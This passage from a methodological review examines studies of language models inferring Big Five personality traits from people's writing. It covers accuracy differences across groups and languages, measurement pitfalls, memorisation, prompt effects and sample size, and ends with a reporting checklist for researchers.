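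The results for gender in the chatbot experiment differ from those on Facebook. GPT-4 missed women's higher neuroticism on Facebook, but in the chatbot experiment the gap between its neuroticism ratings for women and men was 0.24 points larger than the gap in the self-reports. For agreeableness, it had greatly exaggerated the gender difference on Facebook, but here its gap was within 0.04 points of the self-reported one. The Facebook result may therefore have more to do with how women and men write posts than with a stereotype of women that the model applies everywhere. But fifteen messages to a chatbot may also contain fewer clues to a person's gender than Facebook posts do.

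Only two of the 25 differences in correlation were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and both were between income groups. Among people earning less than $50,000, the correlation was 0.24 for conscientiousness and 0.32 for agreeableness, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 among those earning more. The correlations for openness and neuroticism were somewhat higher among men than women, but not significantly. With roughly 280 people in each group, a difference would have to be about 0.15 to be significant, so the study can rule out only large gaps in accuracy.

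The study of diaries and spoken thoughts did not test how its results differ by age, gender or race, according to the University of Michigan's press release.

### Language and culture

There is even less evidence on how the language of a text affects accuracy. The largest sample in the table from outside the English-speaking world is Italian, but that study differed from the one on English Facebook posts in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of language.

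The models made some of the same errors in Italian as in English, such as rating agreeableness and conscientiousness too low. ChatGPT's ratings of the Czech texts were too favourable instead, but the type of text or the prompt could explain that as easily as the language. It still did about as well as human raters, so it can evidently pick up some signs of personality in a language with far fewer speakers than English.

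A comparison using the same posts in both languages would be easier to interpret. Marengo and colleagues could use a model to translate the Italian posts into English, then score them again. If the correlations rose, the models' weaker performance in Italian would be part of the problem. If they stayed the same, the cause would more likely be the posts, the questionnaire or the culture.

Culture can affect both what people write and how they rate themselves. People judge themselves partly against those around them, so someone from a very talkative community may call themselves quiet, while a model that learned mainly from American writing would rate the same person as outgoing. This kind of error would shift the average for a whole country but could leave the ranking of people within it unchanged, much like the extra points GPT-4 gives women.

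The American chatbot experiment gives only a rough idea of how accuracy varies within one country. Correlations were 0.03 to 0.07 lower for non-white participants than for white participants on four of the five traits, and slightly higher on neuroticism. None of these differences was significant. The comparison puts Black, Asian, Native American and other participants into a single group, so it could easily miss a problem that affects only one of them.

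## Why the results are hard to compare

Two studies can report correlations of 0.20 and 0.40 even if their models predict personality equally well. The questionnaire, the sample, the prompt and the choice of measure can each change a result, sometimes by more than the difference between an old model and a new one.

### Random error in the questionnaire

People misread items, answer in a passing mood and would answer a little differently next week. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from such random error. The error makes the scores more spread out but has no connection with the predictions, so it lowers the correlation. Random error in the predictions has the same effect, which gives the attenuation formula:

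observed r = true r × √(reliability of the prediction × reliability of the questionnaire)

In the 2026 interview study by Zhu and colleagues, reliability ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. The table shows the correlation a study would observe if the true correlation were 0.40 and the predictions contained no random error. The last row assumes a typical reliability for a long questionnaire.

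| Questionnaire | Reliability | A true 0.40 appears as |
|---|---|---|
| TIPI agreeableness, Italian Facebook users | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| BFI-10 openness, interviews | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| BFI-10 conscientiousness, interviews | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Long questionnaire | 0.90 | 0.38 |

The formula helps explain the difference between the two Facebook studies. GPT-4 averaged 0.31 on the English posts, whose writers had answered 100 items. The Italian average was 0.17, and those users had answered ten items, with an average reliability of about 0.51. If the long questionnaire had a reliability of 0.90, replacing it with the short one would have lowered GPT-4's average on the English posts to about 0.23. The questionnaire may therefore account for a little over half of the gap.

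These corrections are rough because the usual estimate of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, depends on how strongly the items correlate. Researchers building a two-item scale often choose items that cover different sides of a trait, which lowers alpha even if people would give the same answers a week later. Marengo and colleagues mention the argument that alpha should not count for much in such a short test. If the real reliability for openness were 0.70 instead of 0.42, their corrected correlation would fall from 0.31 to 0.24. Uncorrected correlations are therefore a better first comparison.

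### What a self-report leaves out

The attenuation formula corrects only for random error. If someone consistently describes themselves as tidier than they are, the questionnaire will still look reliable. Zhu and colleagues point out that self-reports partly reflect people's image of themselves, so a model trained or tested on them predicts how people answer a questionnaire rather than personality itself.

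Ratings by friends and relatives would help show whether a model's prediction was bad or a person's self-description was flattering. However, friends and models can be wrong in the same way, for instance if both ratings are based on how carelessly a person writes.

Behaviour is a more independent check. Researchers could count missed appointments over several months to test ratings of conscientiousness, or record how much time people spend with others to test ratings of extraversion. One day's behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, so these records need to cover many days. Wright and colleagues made a partial check of this kind by relating the models' scores to daily behaviour and mental health.

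A model that agrees less with the self-report could even be more useful. Suppose that a self-report and a model's score each correlate at 0.20 with job performance. If they correlate at 0.90 with each other, the best combination of the two correlates at 0.21 with performance, so the model adds almost nothing. If they correlate at only 0.30, the combination reaches 0.25. But random numbers would also agree poorly with the self-report, so a study that measures only agreement cannot show whether a low-agreement model adds new information or just error.

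### Percentages that look better than they are

Many studies report the percentage of people a model correctly labels high or low. If the self-reports and predictions follow bell curves and the researchers split both at the median, turning around the arcsine formula from the first section gives the equivalent correlation:

r = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

An accuracy of 55%, for example, is equivalent to a correlation of only 0.16.

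The conversion from correlation to accuracy fails if the model's cutoff is in the wrong place. With a correlation of 0.31, a model that labels half of the people "high" gets 60% right. If it ranks them in the same order but labels 90% of them "high", accuracy drops to about 54%. A bias towards predicting a trait can therefore hide more than half of a model's advantage over chance.

Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one group is much larger than the other. On the Reddit comments, a program that always answers "no" for conscientiousness is 82% accurate. Unweighted average recall corrects for this by averaging the share of high scorers and the share of low scorers that the model labels correctly. The program that always answers "no" labels 0% of high scorers and 100% of low scorers correctly, so its average is 50%. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Amin, Cambria and Schuller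 as one of the few to report this measure. The best models in that study, which were supervised, had accuracies of 62% to 67% but an unweighted average recall of only about 60%.

"Within one" agreement is an even more lenient measure. In their December 2025 paper, Zhu and colleagues divided scores into low, moderate and high, and counted a prediction as nearly right if it was at most one category away. A program that answered "moderate" for everyone would reach 100% on this measure, because no category is more than one step from the middle. With step-by-step prompting, Llama reached 100% on three traits, but its answers had also become more concentrated in the moderate category.

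Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the exact categories in the same study, it ranged from −0.07 to 0.11 across the models, prompts and traits.

A weak baseline can also make a poor prediction look good. Marengo and colleagues report a "predictive R²" of 0.72 for openness. They calculated it by comparing the models' squared errors with those of random numbers from 1 to 7, whereas the usual R² compares them with the errors from giving everyone the sample average. The 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that the models explained 72% of the differences between people. Since the correlation was 0.20, even the best linear rescaling of the models' scores would explain only about 4%.

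### Repeatable but wrong

A language model's ratings can be repeatable but inaccurate. When Zhu and colleagues repeated their runs of GPT-4.1 mini on the interviews, agreement between runs for the item "is outgoing, sociable" was 0.93, one of the highest values for any item. Yet the model's ratings for this item correlated negatively with people's own answers.

Repeatability sets an upper limit on accuracy. By the attenuation formula, predictions with a reliability of 0.49 cannot correlate with anything at more than 0.70 on average. A reliability of 0.98 raises the limit to 0.99, but the actual correlation can still be much lower.

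Averaging several runs reduces the random part of the error. If a single run has reliability R, the average of k runs has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For conscientiousness in the older year of Italian posts, a single run of GPT-4o had a reliability of 0.64. The formula gives 0.84 for three runs and 0.95 for ten, and Marengo and colleagues also found 0.95 for ten. Going from one run to ten should therefore raise the correlation with the self-report by about a fifth, for example from 0.10 to 0.12. Gemini's ratings of agreeableness were so stable that ten runs would improve the correlation by less than 1%.

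The gain was also small for GPT-4 on the English posts. Even for openness, where agreement between rounds was only 0.73, a single round would probably have given Peters and Matz a correlation of about 0.30 instead of 0.33. Differences in the number of runs therefore explain little of the gap between studies.

Stability may be a bigger problem when a model judges short passages. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) tested 213 measures, such as emotion, engagement and intention, in 15 Polish call-centre conversations. They divided 52 minutes of calls into 552 segments, averaging less than six seconds each, and had GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash rate every segment four times.

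Only 31 of the 213 measures had a single-run reliability of at least 0.90 in all three models. Averaging the four runs raised that number to 89. The most stable measures tended to be mechanical ones, such as counts and lengths, while those that required interpretation varied more.

A model update could raise or lower reliability. Between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, average single-run reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.99 for measures related to adapting the conversation, but fell from 0.98 to 0.85 for measures related to personalisation. A reliability figure for one version therefore may not apply to the next.

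The ratings were of passing states in a few seconds of speech, so the figures should not be applied directly to personality scores based on thousands of words. The study also tested only the consistency of the ratings, not their accuracy. But the results are a useful warning for anyone planning to have a chatbot adjust its behaviour after a single message.

### When the model already has the answer

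A model can score well without inferring personality from the text. Its training data may include the test data, the writer may state the answer, or the model may be able to identify the writer.

The labels for the student essays are the most likely to have been in models' training data, since a file containing both the essays and their personality labels is on a public code-sharing site. The tweets are available only on request, so their labels are less likely to have been included. So far, there is little sign that models have memorised most of the essay labels. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were all 57% to 58% accurate, and a model that had memorised most of the labels would do far better.

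Memorisation of only a few labels would be harder to notice. If a model had memorised the labels of 5% of the students and was right about 57% of the others, its overall accuracy would be 59%. Many of the improvements researchers attribute to better prompts are no larger than this two-point gain. A simple check is to give the model the first half of an essay and see whether it continues word for word, although a model could have memorised a label without being able to reproduce the text. Testing it on new texts that have never been online is safer.

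Writers can also state their traits directly. Removing sentences such as "I'm a very anxious person" and scoring the text again would show how much the result depends on them. This check matters most when a chatbot has asked people about themselves.

Even without such statements, a model may judge people by their subject matter. *LEX-EC* (2026), an audit of zero-shot personality classification, compared several prompts, including one that told the model to rely on patterns of language. In one example, the model labelled a student's written introduction correctly, but its explanation cited the student's subject matter rather than the way the student wrote. Relying on subject matter is fine if the aim is only to predict a questionnaire score, since interests are real evidence of personality. But the result may not carry over to a setting where everyone writes about the same thing, such as job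 applications.

*Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) is the clearest case of a model relying on information from its training. Cao and Kosinski gave ChatGPT-4 only the names of 226 public figures. For each one, it rated how far most people would agree with statements such as "I see Donald Trump as extraverted, enthusiastic." The researchers compared these ratings with the average ratings from 600 human judges.

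ChatGPT-4's correlations ranged from 0.76 for openness to 0.87 for agreeableness, far higher than almost all those found in research on ordinary people's texts. They were also higher than the correlations between individual judges' ratings and the average human rating, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. ChatGPT-3.5's correlations ranged from only 0.25 to 0.77. The abstract states that ChatGPT-4 outperformed models trained for the task, while the main text calls the results comparable.

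ChatGPT-4 was given none of these people's writing, so these results don't show that it can infer personality from text. Its task was to predict their reputation, and its training data contained many descriptions of them. Cao and Kosinski acknowledge that such descriptions may not reflect what public figures are really like.

Two other features of the study raised the correlations. First, it averaged the ratings of many judges, which removes much of the random error, whereas a self-report comes from one person. Second, the public figures differed greatly in personality. ChatGPT-4's list for agreeableness ran from the warlord Joseph Kony to Emma Watson and Mother Teresa, and such people are much easier to rank than a class of psychology students.

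A model's ability to recognise the writer is unlikely to matter for anonymous students or interviewees, but it could matter a great deal in a study of politicians' speeches or well-known bloggers' posts. Removing the writer's name may not be enough, since a model may recognise a famous passage. Researchers can ask the model who wrote each text and exclude those it identifies correctly.

### How much text, and who really wrote it

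More text usually helps, but with diminishing returns. Suppose a model scores a person's posts in equal chunks and averages the results. If the scores for different chunks correlate at 0.3 with each other, the average over ten chunks correlates with the self-report about 1.6 times as strongly as the score from one chunk. Twenty chunks raise this only to about 1.7 times, and no amount of text can raise it above about 1.8, because averaging doesn't remove errors the model makes in every chunk.

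The benefit of more text also depends on the measure. In the July 2025 interview paper by Zhu and colleagues, the first 1,000 words gave higher correlations than the first 100, but for extraversion and openness the root mean square error was lowest with 100 words. A likely reason is that models give ratings closer to the average when they have little text.

A newer problem is that people use chatbots to improve their writing. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite texts by people with known traits, including 2,348 of the student essays, and then applied classifiers trained on the original texts. Rewriting lowered the average F1 score for personality from 0.658 to 0.602. Random guessing scored 0.514, so the classifiers lost almost 40% of their advantage over chance.

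The rewritten texts also made people seem more open, more agreeable and less extraverted. Some traditional links between language and personality disappeared, such as the one between long words and openness.

These classifiers were supervised and had never seen rewritten text in training, so a zero-shot model might lose less accuracy. The test also used only full rewrites, whereas many people ask only for corrections. Still, results from Facebook posts written before 2012 may overstate how well models can predict personality from emails and job applications written today. Private requests to a chatbot are probably less affected, because few people polish a request before sending it.

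### Prompts and missing answers

Prompts differ in length and in the task they describe. With some, the model rates the writer. With others, it rates the text or fills in a questionnaire as if it were the writer. Di Cursi and colleagues told their smaller models to evaluate the text rather than the person, because many models refuse to assess people.

The labels on a scale can also affect the results. The Italian users answered from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", while the models rated them from "very low" to "very high". Marengo and colleagues suggest this mismatch may explain part of the difference in average scores. It would have less effect on the correlations, since stretching or shifting a scale leaves the ranking unchanged.

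Prompt wording seems to matter most for yes-or-no answers. When Piastra and Catellani asked for numerical scores, most of their prompts gave almost identical results.

Researchers also treat missing answers differently. Ji and colleagues filled them in with the most common label, while Di Cursi and colleagues left them out. In the Reddit data, GPT-4 gave no usable answer for 679 of the 14,221 texts, or 4.8%. If it was 60% accurate on the rest, its accuracy on all the texts would be between 57% and 62%, depending on how many of the missing labels it would have got right. With the short prompt, Phi-3 gave usable answers for less than a fifth of the essays, so its results cover only those.

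### Small samples and chosen results

The table shows the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.30 for different sample sizes.

| People | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 33 | −0.05 to 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 300 | 0.19 to 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 to 0.36 |

In a study of 100 people, chance can easily make a model that is no better than the average older method look useless or better than a close friend at judging personality.

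The results depend on how widely personality scores vary in the sample, as well as on its size. The spread of the Twitter users' extraversion scores was about 30% narrower than normal, which would reduce a correlation of 0.30 to 0.22 under the standard formula for a restricted range. A spread 25% wider than normal would raise the same correlation to 0.37, and samples built from pooled cohorts can have a much wider spread than that.

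Small samples are especially misleading when researchers try many things and highlight the best result. The first Kent State study, *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (2025), tested two models with two scoring methods on five traits, which produced 20 correlations from 102 people. If the models' scores were unrelated to the participants' traits and the 20 correlations were independent, the highest would still be about 0.19 on average. The correlations were not independent because they came from the same interviews, so the expected maximum would be somewhat lower.

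Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned their model twice and reported both correlations for extraversion, 0.39 and 0.17. A team that trained the model only once could have reported either.

There is no good estimate of how many disappointing results researchers leave unpublished. They can reduce the problem by registering their main prompt, model and measure before they see the questionnaire scores.

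### Old models and changing figures

Most published results come from models at least a generation behind the strongest ones of late 2026. The table lists the main general-purpose models that researchers have tested on texts by real people without extra training, with the year each came out.

| Model | Year | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Facebook posts |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | Facebook posts, essays, tweets, job interviews |
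| GPT-4 | 2023 | Facebook posts, essays, Reddit comments, chatbot conversations |
| Phi-3, Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3.1 | 2023–2024 | Facebook posts, essays, Reddit comments |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | Italian Facebook posts |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Essays, tweets, Reddit comments, Italian Facebook posts, interviews |
| Llama 3.3 | 2024 | Interviews |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 2025 | Interviews |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini | 2025 | Interviews |
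| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | Chatbot conversations |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Hour-long written interviews |

Ringwald and colleagues used newer large models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, to score the video diaries for psychological problems instead of the Big Five. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 appear only in the study with simulated life-story interviews.

It is unclear whether the newest models would do much better. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 greatly improved predictions of some traits of public figures, but on Facebook posts it raised the average correlation only from 0.27 to 0.31. In the interviews, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 mini on most traits.

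Repeating an old study with a new model would show how much has changed, if the old result is clear. Peters and Matz name the exact versions they used, from 1 and 14 March 2023. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, Amin and colleagues identify theirs only as ChatGPT, accessed on 30 January 2023. Once a company withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can run it again, even if they know its exact name. Open models avoid this problem because researchers can keep a copy.

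Published figures also change between versions of the same study. Llama's average error for "tends to be lazy" was 2.1 points in the July 2025 version of the interview study and 2.6 in the December paper. The share of people whose Big Five category the models got exactly right rose from 14–42% to 23–49%. The main correlations stayed the same.

Summaries of earlier studies add further errors. A table in the 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues lists the Facebook study by Peters and Matz as a test of GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral on student essays. Peters and Matz tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and did not use the essays. Zhu and colleagues describe the study correctly in their main text, but a reader who relied on the table alone would think its results came from a different kind of text.

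### A reporting checklist

Some of these points follow recommendations by Di Cursi and colleagues, who ask researchers to publish the distribution of traits and texts, results for each group and the number of unusable answers. A study that reports the following would be much easier to compare with others:

- Say who wrote the texts, why they wrote them, how many words each person contributed and whether they used AI to write.
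- Name the questionnaire, and give the number of items and the reliability for each trait in this sample.
- Give the average and standard deviation of both the self-reports and the predictions.
- Report an uncorrected correlation with a confidence interval for every trait, and put any corrected figure beside it.
- Compare the error with that of giving everyone the sample average.
- If the model sorts people into groups, give the size of each group and the full table of right and wrong labels.
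- Publish the complete prompt, the exact model version, the dates and the settings.
- State how many runs went into each score and how well they agreed.
- Count refusals and other unusable answers, and explain what happened to them.
- List every model and prompt tried, and say which one was the main test before the results came in.
- For pooled samples, repeat the analysis within each original group, and do the same for gender and age.
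- For supervised models, keep all of a person's texts on the same side of the split between training and testing, and repeat the split several times.
- Check whether the model has seen the texts or can name the writer, and score the texts again without explicit self-descriptions.
- Where possible, include ratings by people who know the writer, ratings by strangers who read the same text, and some record of behaviour.
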